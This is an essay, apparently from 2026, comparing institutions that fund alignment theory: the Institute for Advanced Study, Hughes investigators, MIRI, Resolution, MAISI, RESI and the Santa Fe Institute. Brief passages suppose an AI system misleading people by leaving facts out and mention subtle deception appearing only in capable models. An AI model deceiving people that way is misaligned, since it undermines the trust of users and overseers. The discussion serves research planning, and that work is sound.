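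A mathematician who takes up alignment theory is moving far from their original field, and would probably be less productive by ordinary academic measures for several years, even if the move was a good one.

### The Institute's prize-winners

None of these studies is about an endowed institute. As evidence, the Institute for Advanced Study usually points to its former scholars. After the 2018 awards, it counted 42 of the 60 Fields medallists and more than 30 Nobel laureates among its past and present professors and members.

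The count of prize-winners is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the effect of being there. It includes people who stayed for a term and people who had done their best-known work elsewhere. Robert Langlands, a permanent professor from 1972, set out the ideas that made him famous in a 1967 letter, when he was at Princeton University. Members also compete for their places, so if the faculty choose well, the list of prize-winners will be long even if a year at the institute doesn't improve anyone's research.

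A better test would compare the later work of applicants the Institute barely accepted with that of applicants it barely rejected. Many of those it rejects must be about as good as the weakest it accepts. If the accepted group went on to do better work, that would be evidence that the Institute helped.

One of the Institute's most influential projects was also one of its least typical. In late 1945 John von Neumann, a professor in the School of Mathematics, persuaded the Institute to let him build an electronic computer. The money came largely from the US Army and Navy, and later from the Atomic Energy Commission, all of which had practical uses in mind. Von Neumann hired engineers, who worked near scholars who had come to Princeton to avoid practical work of this kind.

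The machine was running by 1951. It carried out calculations for the hydrogen bomb, and a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney used it to develop weather forecasting by computer. Von Neumann's team circulated their designs freely, and other laboratories built their own versions, including ones at Los Alamos and the University of Illinois.

Von Neumann left for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1955 and died in 1957. The Institute handed the computer to Princeton University, which switched it off in 1958. According to George Dyson's history *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), many of the professors had never thought engineering belonged at the Institute. They also had practical reasons for stopping, because the project had lost its leader and computer companies could now build better machines. But the Institute could have kept a group working on the theory and uses of computing, and it gave up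 a field in which it had been among the world leaders.

Von Neumann's permanent post let him start a project his colleagues disliked, but he had no successor because those colleagues had a large say in what came next. The project therefore supports giving an exceptional person a free hand, but it does little to show that a faculty of theorists will recognise an important new subject. It is also weak evidence for research without deliverables, since it had outside sponsors, a definite thing to build and an obvious way to tell whether it worked.

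### Feynman's and Hamming's complaints

The physicist Richard Feynman, who saw the Institute for Advanced Study from Princeton University in the 1940s, thought its freedom did harm. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he pitied the great minds who sat in a lovely house by the woods with no classes to teach. When they ran out of ideas, as everyone sometimes does, they had no students asking questions and no experimenters to talk to, and they felt guilty but still had no ideas. Feynman thought that teaching gave him something useful to do when he had no ideas, and that students' questions often led him back to good problems.

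Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent most of his career at Bell Labs, was harsher in a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*. He said the Institute had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created, because scientists who were superb before they arrived were only good afterwards.

Hamming's comparison is unfair in one respect, because the Institute appoints permanent professors for superb work they have already done, and few people match such work later, wherever they are. Einstein was 54 when he arrived. He spent much of the next two decades on a unified theory of physics that failed, but he might well have done the same in Berlin. In 1935 he and two younger colleagues at the Institute also published a paper on the strangeness of quantum theory, which physicists came to regard as fundamental about thirty years later.

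Other professors did much of their best work after they arrived. Harish-Chandra joined the permanent faculty in 1963 and published some of his deepest results in 1965 and 1966. Edward Witten arrived in 1987 and changed the direction of string theory in 1995. These cases show that the Institute doesn't ruin everyone, but they can't show how many professors would have done better elsewhere.

Hamming also had an explanation that does not depend on the Institute. He thought famous scientists stop working on small problems because only great ones seem worthy of them, and so miss the small problems that can grow into great results. The evidence on Fields medallists fits this quite well, since their output fell after the prize wherever they worked. But unlike Hamming's scientists, many medallists moved into new fields, which hardly suggests they were protecting their reputations.

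Feynman's complaint is harder to dismiss because it concerns isolation more than security. The Hughes investigators, who did best with long funding, stayed at universities, typically with groups of 10 to 25 students, postdocs and technicians. After tenure, output held up in the subjects where professors work in teams and fell in several where they work alone. Neither finding shows that working around other people was the cause, because the teams also brought in grants and shared the work of writing papers. No study described here compares professors who teach with equally good ones who do not.

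Feynman's own career supports both sides. In the same memoir he describes feeling burnt out at Cornell after the war. The Institute and Princeton University offered him a joint post, with enough teaching to meet his objections to the Institute. He thought the offer absurdly generous, decided that he wasn't responsible for other people's expectations, and resolved to do physics for fun. Soon afterwards he saw someone throw a plate in the cafeteria and, out of curiosity, worked out why it wobbled. He traced his Nobel Prize-winning work back to that calculation. The story supports Flexner's case for research driven by curiosity, but it also fits Feynman's objection to the Institute, because he was teaching at the time.

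### From biology to theory

Most of the evidence comes from biomedicine or from people who were already successful. The Hughes study is the only one here that compares in detail similar scientists under different funding terms, and its subjects ran large, well-equipped laboratories. The studies of medals and tenure cover people who had already passed a rigorous selection. None of the studies followed anyone like Garrabrant in 2013, who had a promising idea in a subject that almost nobody else worked on.

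Manso's argument about dismissal should still apply to theorists, because people who would lose their income after one failure have a reason to choose safe problems in any subject. The delay in the Hughes results may also apply, though its length may differ. A theorist has no equipment to replace and could change direction in a week, but may need much longer to discover that the new direction is wrong; logical induction took Garrabrant about three years.

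The Hughes effect would probably not be the same size in alignment theory. Part of it may have come from money for staff and equipment, and a theorist can spend only so much on either. The effect was also measured in citations, which work fairly well as a measure of quality in a field where thousands of laboratories read one another's papers. Alignment theory has so few authors that a few friends could make a weak paper highly cited.

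The second Hughes review would be the hardest part to copy. Hughes could be lenient after five years because a panel of eminent biologists, all from outside the programme, would judge the work strictly later. An alignment institute could offer a lenient first term immediately, but a strict second review would require outsiders who understood the work well enough to end someone's appointment. Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI suggests that such people would be hard to find.

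## Where is alignment theory done now, and on what terms?

In 2013, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski began looking for what became logical induction. MIRI, the nonprofit that supported them, received $4.25 million in grants from Open Philanthropy in 2016 and 2017. In 2024 it turned away from technical research towards policy and public communication. Garrabrant and Demski still work on agent foundations, now at Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 and has since secured a grant of up to $160 million.

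No other employer of alignment theorists has announced anything on this scale. Elsewhere, theorists work at small nonprofits, universities and AI companies, or rely on short fellowships and project grants. Two Oxford institutes that studied related questions, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, have closed.

### Small nonprofits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, which the computer scientist Paul Christiano founded in 2021, looks for a systematic way to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour. It is small and wants people with a strong mathematics background, according to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Simplex grew out of Adam Shai's attempt to apply computational mechanics, a theory from physics, to what goes on inside AI models. Both groups are now expanding.

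Groups like these can give a theorist a lot of freedom. For years MIRI gave theorists open-ended jobs with no milestones, but only while its leaders thought the research was worth funding. Its 2026 research fellowship is in technical governance, the technical side of regulating AI. The fellowship lasts eight weeks and pays $1,200 a week, according to Granted AI, a site that lists grants.

Large funders were also moving away from agent foundations and towards applied research, according to *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024). Kidd, who helps to run MATS, was explaining a personal grant of $25,000 to PIBBSS, a programme that brings academics from other fields into AI safety and had helped Shai develop his ideas. Kidd wanted somewhere in the field to remain open to "weird ideas", and worried that PIBBSS was becoming more conventional. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, replied that many intriguing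 theories had come to nothing because they had no experiments to guide them. A theorist at a small nonprofit in those years could therefore lose support because a funder, a director or a programme's founder had changed their mind about theory, regardless of the quality of the theorist's work.

### Courses and fellowships

Newcomers usually start with something much shorter. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, ran its first month-long course in London in April 2026 and scheduled several more for later that year. According to Iliad's *Announcement*, the syllabus includes agent foundations and learning theory, and participants who do very well can move on to a three-month fellowship with a mentor. Iliad said it would choose people for the later courses by their estimated mathematical strength. One of those courses came with $5,000 for travel and housing.

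These programmes grew out of a six-week residency that Iliad and PIBBSS ran together in January and February 2026. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* offered $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. Mathematics institutes have run similar events. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* ran for six weeks in late 2025 and was for mathematicians who wanted to contribute but did not know where to begin.

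A month is long enough to find out whether one likes a subject. A capable mathematician might settle a well-posed question in three months, but Garrabrant spent about six months on the Benford test before anything worked. MATS lasts ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, but Kidd thought that people who connect theory with experiment would ideally have 12 to 24 months. Kidd also thought they should be chosen for their own research ideas rather than for how well they fit a mentor's plans.

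A few posts do last that long. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* advertises two-year postdoctoral fellowships in mathematics for AI safety, which the institute, in Toronto, runs jointly with Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS). A Flatiron fellow's first term is also two years, but an alignment theorist has far fewer employers to apply to afterwards.

### Project grants

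The largest public source of project grants has been the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and team strength, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their budgets, work plans and explanations of how the work would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Fewer than one in thirteen applications succeeded, and the average award was about £450,000.

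Theorists benefited from this funding. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, including what happens when designers can make a system forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. All four already had senior university posts, which they will still have when the grant runs out. Someone in Garrabrant's position in 2013, with a half-formed idea and no employer in the field, would have struggled to write a convincing plan for developing it.

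The fund has also proved irregular. When AISI announced the 60 projects, it said applications for another round would open in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Several people who ran the fund left in 2026 to found Resolution. The money had come from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so a second round would have needed many funders to decide separately to give again.

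Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), supports 15 smaller projects with up to £500,000 each through Mathematics for Safe AI. Dalrymple (2023) set out this research area, one of ARIA's original ones, in a document of the same name. In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its portfolio and made Mathematics for Safe AI part of an area called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

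### Universities and AI companies

Universities offer the longest posts. A tenured professor can take up alignment theory without asking anyone, and grants pay for students and travel. Three engineers at the University of Southern California, for instance, won $400,000 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to design mathematical guardrails against misaligned behaviour (USC Viterbi, *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors*, 2026). Getting tenure is harder, because departments mostly hire in subjects they already teach. A young theorist generally has to earn it with other work.

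Even so, some people have left these posts. Daniel Murfet gave up tenure in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus, a small alignment nonprofit, and Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, went on leave in 2026 to join OpenAI. Two cases are weak evidence, but both men already had the security that an endowed institute would offer, and chose colleagues and access to AI systems over it.

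AI companies have the best models, a great deal of computing power and high pay, but they make no lasting commitment to theory. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. It disbanded the team within a year. In a recent job notice, *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, OpenAI warns candidates that the alignment team's priorities shift with new evidence, new risks and the needs of the organisation. Shifting priorities make sense for a company that has to release products safely, but they make it a risky place for a researcher who expects to spend three years confused about a problem.

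### Resolution

In June 2026, researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus launched a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution, because a friend's company had been using the name Sequent for about a month (Irving, *We're changing our name*).

Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist and had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where he helped establish the now-standard method of training AI models on human feedback. Murfet came from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematics that relates the geometry of a network's possible settings to what the network learns.

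Resolution originally aimed to raise between $100 million and $150 million, and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It has already exceeded the fundraising target. Coefficient Giving has promised a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. As with the matching gifts at the Institute for Advanced Study, the conditions are for managers to meet and do not depend on the researchers' results.

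Coefficient Giving decided on the grant within six weeks of the first conversation. In 2016 it had put MIRI's papers through a long outside review before giving $500,000. Six weeks is very little time for a review of that kind on a grant 320 times as large, so it probably relied on the founders' records, much as the Simons Foundation does when it chooses Investigators.

When it announced the grant, Resolution did not say how many years the money should last, but a rough estimate is possible. A notice on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* offers $198,000 for an operations job and gives an expected headcount of more than 60 within six months. Sixty people at that salary would cost $11.9 million a year. Computing could add substantially to that. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents turned a long proof from algebraic geometry into a form that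 a computer can check, using about $135,000 of computing in about a week. Running one job of that size all year would cost $7 million. On these figures, the base grant would last less than six years, even without counting rent, benefits or further growth.

Resolution's leaders do not intend to make the money last. They think superintelligence may arrive within a few years. Much of their early work relies on AI systems to speed up research, and if the early work goes well, they plan to raise at least ten times their original target. Their next funding therefore depends on results, even if no contract specifies them.

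#### Research directors

Resolution has what its founders call a federated structure, in which a handful of research directors report to Irving and each choose the direction, culture and staff of their own area. The areas depend on who joins, but could include learning theory, game theory and scalable oversight, which looks for ways that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Resolution has also advertised for philosophers, in its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. Flexner recruited in much the same way, choosing people before subjects, except that each of Resolution's directors can hire without a vote of the others.

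The founders had three reasons for putting all of this in one organisation. First, ideas from one area often fill gaps in another. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue and a human judges. Game theorists may be able to show that the best strategy in debate is safe, but that is no use if ordinary training never leads the systems to that strategy. Whether it does is a question for learning theorists. If separate groups exchanged ideas only every six months, and superintelligence were a few years off, they would have very few exchanges left. Second, Resolution expects AI companies to share their best models only with outsiders who have good security, which a group of five people can hardly afford. Third, a large organisation finds it easier to raise a large sum.

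The founders of Resolution could have joined an AI company, which would have solved both the security and access problems. They gave two reasons for staying out. If they find only obstacles to alignment, they want to be free to say so loudly. They also believe that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that people who join to do something else get drawn into urgent work on the next model. They admit that the same could happen at Resolution.

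Their independence may become harder to judge as their funding grows. Resolution hopes for donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's IPO, and a donor whose fortune depends on an AI company's share price might not want to hear that alignment is out of reach.

#### The agent foundations team

Garrabrant and Demski work in a team of five with Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they are continuing MIRI's research, with current projects on what concepts are, trust between agents, and better foundations for game theory. Like Flexner, Gillen thinks curiosity should guide research. He wants it to guide the team alongside the danger from AI, because without it "it's easy to slip away from the deep confusions" that the team needs to resolve.

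Gillen thinks the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that slowing the race to build it matters more than technical research. Before joining, he also worried that Resolution's work on automated research might make AI systems more capable. He now thinks it probably won't, but he doesn't want people to take the team's arrival as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

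Most employers would not want to read this from a new team. Resolution took the five on anyway, which is good evidence that its research directors have autonomy. It is much weaker evidence that the team will still be there in ten years. Agent foundations is the slowest of Resolution's subjects, and the organisation must show donors results quickly. If money ran short, a director would have to defend a team whose own leader expects little from it on the timetable the rest of the organisation assumes.

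Resolution also does not plan to hire early-career people who need much mentoring, though Gillen's team hopes to take interns and junior researchers later. The founders concede that they may make things worse for younger people by recruiting experienced researchers whom other groups need. They plan to give a small part of the base grant to outside researchers and shared infrastructure, and would like someone to create posts like postdoctoral fellowships for younger people with their own ideas.

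### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

The second new institute, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), has a quite different plan. It will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from people who build advanced AI. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that MAISI has an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, co-founded the institute and is its scientific director.

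MAISI's first full research semester starts in January 2027. MAISI has no parent university or company, but its seminars, working groups and guest lectures will look familiar to anyone from a mathematics department. Its researchers will sometimes skip peer review and publish in lecture notes or blogs, because Tsimerman regards the work as a race. He told Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that he would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before MAISI opened. Publishing this way is a career risk for junior visitors, who will return to departments that count journal papers, but not for tenured ones.

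MAISI is the current host most like the School of Mathematics at the Institute for Advanced Study during one of its special years. But it has not announced a permanent faculty like the School's, who would keep a line of research going between visits. A semester is also short for someone changing fields.

The $10 million grant will not last long either. If MAISI paid each visitor $70,000, about what the Institute for Advanced Study spends per fellowship, thirty visitors would cost $2.1 million a semester. The grant would last less than five semesters, even with nothing spent on staff or offices.

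After winning the medal, Tsimerman announced that he would leave Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI because he thought a machine-learning laboratory was the best place for him to do it, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. The news of MAISI came about six weeks later. Hemmadi described him as on leave from the university to work at OpenAI, and in the same report named him as MAISI's scientific director. Be Giant called him a Toronto professor who was shifting his focus to MAISI. He has most likely kept his university post to return to and taken on the institute in addition to his OpenAI job, but neither report explains how he divides his time.

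If Tsimerman holds both jobs, MAISI gains a director who knows what the companies are building. It also loses some of the independence that Resolution's founders wanted, because he might find it awkward to say publicly that his other employer's plans will fail. He continued to make the public case for mathematics in December, in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026), calling it critical to understanding the theoretical foundation of a technology.

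Another new institute has a similar plan on the opposite coast. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to help found it. RESI will have visitors and working groups, and each group's leaders will decide how to run it. The founders hope to give AI safety exact definitions and methods that provably meet them, as their field did for secrecy when it replaced ad hoc codes. They promise to protect junior researchers' credit and careers while sharing ideas early. RESI accepts donations from the public and has not yet named its first topics or group leaders.

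### Money, posts and discretion compared

None of the nonprofits described here has announced an endowment. Universities have them, but alignment theory has no guaranteed share.

| Host | Lasting money | Long posts | Discretion over people and topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small nonprofits | No | Open-ended jobs while funders and leaders stay interested | Yes |
| Iliad | No | No: three weeks to three months | Some, under a mentor |
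| Alignment Project | No | No | Little: reviewers choose among proposals |
| Universities | Yes, but not for this subject | Yes, with tenure | Professors choose topics; departments choose professors |
| AI companies | Large incomes, no commitment to theory | Open-ended jobs, changing priorities | Yes, within the company's needs |
| Resolution | Several years' worth | Staff jobs; no tenure announced | Yes, for each research director |
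| MAISI | Two years or so | No: one semester | Probably, for the scientific director |
| RESI | No endowment announced | None announced | Yes, for leaders of working groups |

Theorists can fairly easily find discretion over their research, then, and those who want a long post can try for tenure in a neighbouring subject. But no lasting money seems to be set aside for alignment theory anywhere. For now, the work depends instead on the confidence of Coefficient Giving, which is Resolution's only funder so far and provided MAISI's first grant. Its grants can be very generous, but funders' opinion of agent foundations has already changed greatly in a short time. In 2024 Kidd saw the large funders leaving the subject, and two years later the biggest of them was paying for five people to work on it full time.

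## What do mathematics and physics have that alignment theory lacks?

Alignment theorists, unlike most mathematicians, have no accepted way to show that they are making progress. This is partly why funders' opinion of agent foundations could swing so far in two years. Mathematicians and theoretical physicists also have university posts to go back to and no deadline to meet, and they can usually publish and test their findings without a company's permission. The institutes that employ them rely on these advantages, often without thinking about them.

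### Proofs and definitions

Suppose a theorist proves that a certain training method always produces an honest AI system. As with logical induction, the result is only as good as its central definition, here that of "honest". If an honest system is one that never states what it calculates to be false, it can still mislead people by leaving things out. If it has to give people an accurate impression of all the important facts, someone must decide which facts are important, and a proof can't settle that. A commenter on *What just happened?*, a recent retrospective on alignment research, points out that people who all care about integrity disagree about which facts those are.

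Theorists disagree about whole research programmes for the same reason. *What just happened?* argues that agent foundations is the only subfield of alignment that still consistently aims at scientific progress, in the sense of finding new concepts that replace old ones. The deep insights it lists include Löbian cooperation, a proof that two programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a game where each would gain by cheating. A theorist whom the paper on Löbian cooperation cites for its main result replied that agent foundations was "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, with little connection to the AI systems companies are now building.

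Nobody in that exchange doubted the proof, but they disagreed about whether it was progress in alignment, and one person with every reason to call it progress said it wasn't. Another commenter objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those in physics. The reply was that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, though some subjects have indeed never had such a theory.

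In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025), who works in that field, tries to explain why outsiders find it so hard to judge. Altair describes days of reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. The work isn't pure mathematics, because it aims to understand agents in the real world, but Altair finds it hard even to imagine a relevant experiment. Altair compares this to the work of Alan Turing, who in 1936 established what computers can and cannot do, years before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one.

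An anonymous commenter replied to the post that for every elegant theory that fits the world, there are countless elegant theories that don't, and people remember only the ones that do. The commenter added that computation may have been an unusually easy idea to define. Another commenter answered with a list of ideas that began with someone thinking hard, including Einstein's on simultaneity, and noted that most experiments lead nowhere too.

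Others questioned whether Turing was a good example. As they remembered it, he was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics that David Hilbert had posed, and Altair admitted to being unsure. Hilbert had asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical statement. Turing's definition of such a procedure let him prove that none could, so other logicians could see straight away that the definition was useful. After more than three years, Altair still had no theory to test and thought that producing one might take several more.

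Mathematicians, like alignment theorists, cannot prove that their definitions are the right ones. No theorem shows that Turing's definition of computation captures everything people mean by the word. Logicians accept it largely because Alonzo Church and others started from different ideas and arrived at definitions that cover the same functions. If several alignment theorists independently arrived at equivalent definitions of a goal, outsiders would have good reason to take the definition seriously, even without an experiment. Agent foundations does not yet have any agreement as convincing as the one on computation.

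For now, funders of alignment theory have to rely on a few people's opinions, whereas a funder of number theory who wanted another opinion could ask any of several hundred professors. In 2016, MIRI predicted that Open Philanthropy's reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, because they did not have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were not much evidence against it, but a programme that was making no progress could make the same prediction. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017), a single enthusiastic review helped persuade the funder to give much more the next year, but its technical advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical.

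### Careers outside the institute

The Institute for Advanced Study can count on universities to employ its members afterwards, but an alignment institute could not, so it would have to keep people longer or see many of them leave the field. A mathematician whose project fails still has courses to teach and students to supervise, but when MIRI gave up its main line of research in 2020, some of the people particularly suited to it left for other work.

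A discipline also gives people somewhere to report small advances. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, complained in 2018 that no AI journal or conference would take a paper whose main point was that its authors had been confused about something and were now slightly less confused. He admitted that his own academic papers explained this kind of progress badly as a result.

However, an established discipline can hold a new subject back. According to *What just happened?*, the pressure to publish has led machine learning theorists to spend years on unrealistically simple cases because they are easier to prove things about. The physicist Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate involved in the Santa Fe Institute from early on, had a similar view of the sciences in general. Anderson (1992) traced several new fields to flexible places such as Bell Laboratories and the Rockefeller Institute,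 and described Santa Fe as an attempt to build an institution for the gaps between established fields.

On this view, the lack of university posts is a reason to found an institute. But the scientists at Bell Laboratories had trained in physics, chemistry or engineering, and could get jobs in those subjects if a new idea failed. A tenured mathematician who spends two years on alignment has the same protection, but a young theorist who has worked only on alignment, much of it in online forums, lacks it.

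### A theory with a deadline

Pure mathematicians can follow a question wherever it leads. Alignment theorists can do this for a while, but their work eventually has to help with AI systems that people build, and it has to be ready in time to do so.

MIRI ran into this problem with a programme it began in 2017 to find a new way of building AI that would be easier to understand than gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by many small corrections. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". MIRI dropped it partly because it was going too slowly. Soares wrote that the field was "working under a deadline" and that slow work should give way to projects with a real chance of shaping the first very capable systems. He and some of his colleagues still had hope in the theory, and at the Institute for Advanced Study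 that would have been reason enough to continue.

Some researchers doubt that more theory is what alignment needs. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that researchers mainly need ways to turn more computing power into systems that are more honest, follow people's intentions better and are easier to monitor, rather than one clever insight that the field has missed. If that is right, a quiet institute for theorists would do little good, even if it chose them well.

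In a discussion under the critical essay *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a commenter who had surveyed agent foundations for a talk at a university in Tokyo made the more specific complaint that nobody had tried to find out whether ChatGPT uses something like logical induction, or how Gemini updates its beliefs. Since 2014, the commenter wrote, theorists had been developing mathematics that supposedly applied to any agent, and since 2022 they had had capable language models to apply it to.

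The main defence was that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, and results from today's systems may not carry over to it. An AI system might even invent a new kind of AI that works differently. Another commenter agreed that it was impossible to study superintelligence directly, but thought that current systems give useful information about the ones companies will build later. This seems the better argument, because evidence that might not carry over is still worth having, especially when it is easy to get.

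Cole Wyeth, a mathematician, has tried a small test of this sort. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly. Wyeth predicted that language models would imitate it reasonably well without special training. The prediction could have been wrong, but Wyeth reported in a comment on Altair's post that the models apparently do. Wyeth called the connection very loose, and the result makes no AI system safer.

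A practical aim therefore has some advantages for theorists. Another of Altair's critics compared agent foundations to string theory, which mostly concerns energies far beyond the reach of any particle accelerator. But alignment theorists can at least try out their definitions on a language model.

### MIRI's closed research

MIRI also kept most of its 2017 programme secret. Soares announced in *2018 Update* (November 2018) that MIRI would keep its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

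The main worry was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares gave two examples of how a theoretical idea can turn out. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed, makes calculations more reliable but no faster. Probability theory, however, became central to machine learning. Soares did not think anyone could tell in advance which of these a new idea about alignment would resemble.

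MIRI's researchers had also noticed that they avoided some ideas for fear of where they might lead. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's unfinished work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which were far less useful to other scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.

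Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks but thought that research would still go faster overall. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because fewer people could try working with it. Outside theorists could not build on its results or point out its mistakes. Donors would have less information to judge it by, and keeping secrets would take time and cause friction. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, was more neutral. He told Axios (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018) that MIRI's decision was useful partly because it would provide data on what happens when a group does this.

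Two years later, Soares did not know whether the programme had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Other researchers could not help answer this or learn which approaches to avoid, since MIRI had not released the technical details. MIRI spent over $7.4 million in 2020, although this also covered other research and moving its staff during the pandemic.

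The expected loss of donors is harder to see, because by December 2020 MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, more than two thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and it decided not to hold a winter fundraiser. The failure also doesn't show that secrecy was to blame, since ambitious research often fails when it is done openly too. MIRI did publish some theory in 2020, including Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Other theorists could at least read and criticize that work.

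Physicists have kept secrets for similar reasons. In 1940 American physicists began to hold back papers on nuclear fission in case they helped Germany build a bomb. The Manhattan Project then brought together enough physicists to check one another's work in secret. A small alignment institute would have too few people to do that. An endowment would also free it from regular review by funders, so if it kept its research secret, only its own staff could notice a mistake.

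### Access to frontier models

A number theorist can study prime numbers without anyone's permission. Physicists at Perimeter don't own a particle accelerator, but they can use the results that laboratories such as CERN publish. An alignment theorist who wants to know whether a definition of "goal" fits a frontier model may need to examine the model's internals, and the companies that build the best models rarely let outsiders do so.

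How much access to frontier models matters depends on the question. One commenter on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* suggested trying the theory on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose design and training are public. That may be enough for questions about how neural networks learn in general, but not for questions about behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems, such as a subtle kind of deception. Access would not help Altair much at present, because Altair does not think any existing model shows the kind of agency that the theory is about. An institute could therefore start without frontier models, but it would probably need an arrangement with at least one company once its theorists had something to test.

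### Santa Fe before it had standards

Altair hopes that agents will turn out to be like computation, with one clean definition that makes everything else easier. In a comment on Altair's post, Mateusz Bagiński suggested that agents might be more like complex systems, where people can prove a few neat results but have to observe or simulate the rest.

The Santa Fe Institute may be the closest precedent for an alignment institute. It opened in 1984 to study systems with many interacting parts, such as economies, ecosystems and immune systems, before there was agreement on what made a system complex. Anderson (1991) still saw some urgency in deciding whether complexity was part of physics.

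In June 1995 the science writer John Horgan published *From Complexity to Perplexity*, a long attack on complexity research, in *Scientific American* (Horgan 1995). He reported that a physicist had counted at least 31 definitions of complexity. One of them measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe it. By this measure, a page of random typing is more complex than a page of *Finnegans Wake*, because it has no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Researchers had considered dropping the word "complexity", but according to Horgan they always decided that it was too useful for publicity to give up.

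Several of the harshest critics had connections to the institute. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who helped found it, complained that people would run a simulation, notice that it looked a bit like something in nature, and treat it as a model of that thing. He said the institute's major discovery so far was that "it's very hard to do science on complex systems". The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited twice, called artificial life, the attempt to reproduce lifelike behaviour in computer programs, "basically a fact-free science".

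Horgan thought the whole field rested on a bad argument. Simple rules can produce very complicated patterns on a computer, but it does not follow that simple rules produced the complicated patterns in the world. Thirty years later, Altair's anonymous critic made much the same objection to elegant theories of agency.

The institute's best-known ideas were in doubt by then. Christopher Langton and Norman Packard had proposed that systems process information best at the "edge of chaos", between rigid order and randomness. Two other Santa Fe researchers, James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell, studied the same kind of simulation and did not find this. Mitchell said supporters responded by changing the definition.

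Per Bak, a physicist on the Santa Fe faculty, had a more precise theory. As grains fall on a sandpile, it settles into a state in which small avalanches are common and large ones rare, in a fixed mathematical proportion. Bak saw the same pattern in earthquakes, stock markets and extinctions, and concluded that one theory might explain them all. Researchers in Chicago then tested the theory with real sand, which did not behave as he predicted, although Bak pointed to other experiments that supported him. Crutchfield's deeper objection was that "if a theory applies to everything, it may really apply to nothing."

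### Replies to Horgan

Horgan's timing was good, because the press was already losing interest in complexity. In December, the Times Higher Education book review *Whole truths false in part* (1995) described "the predictable backlash following the honeymoon". Brian Arthur, an economist at Santa Fe, had told Horgan that journalists were responsible for 90% of the exaggerated claims.

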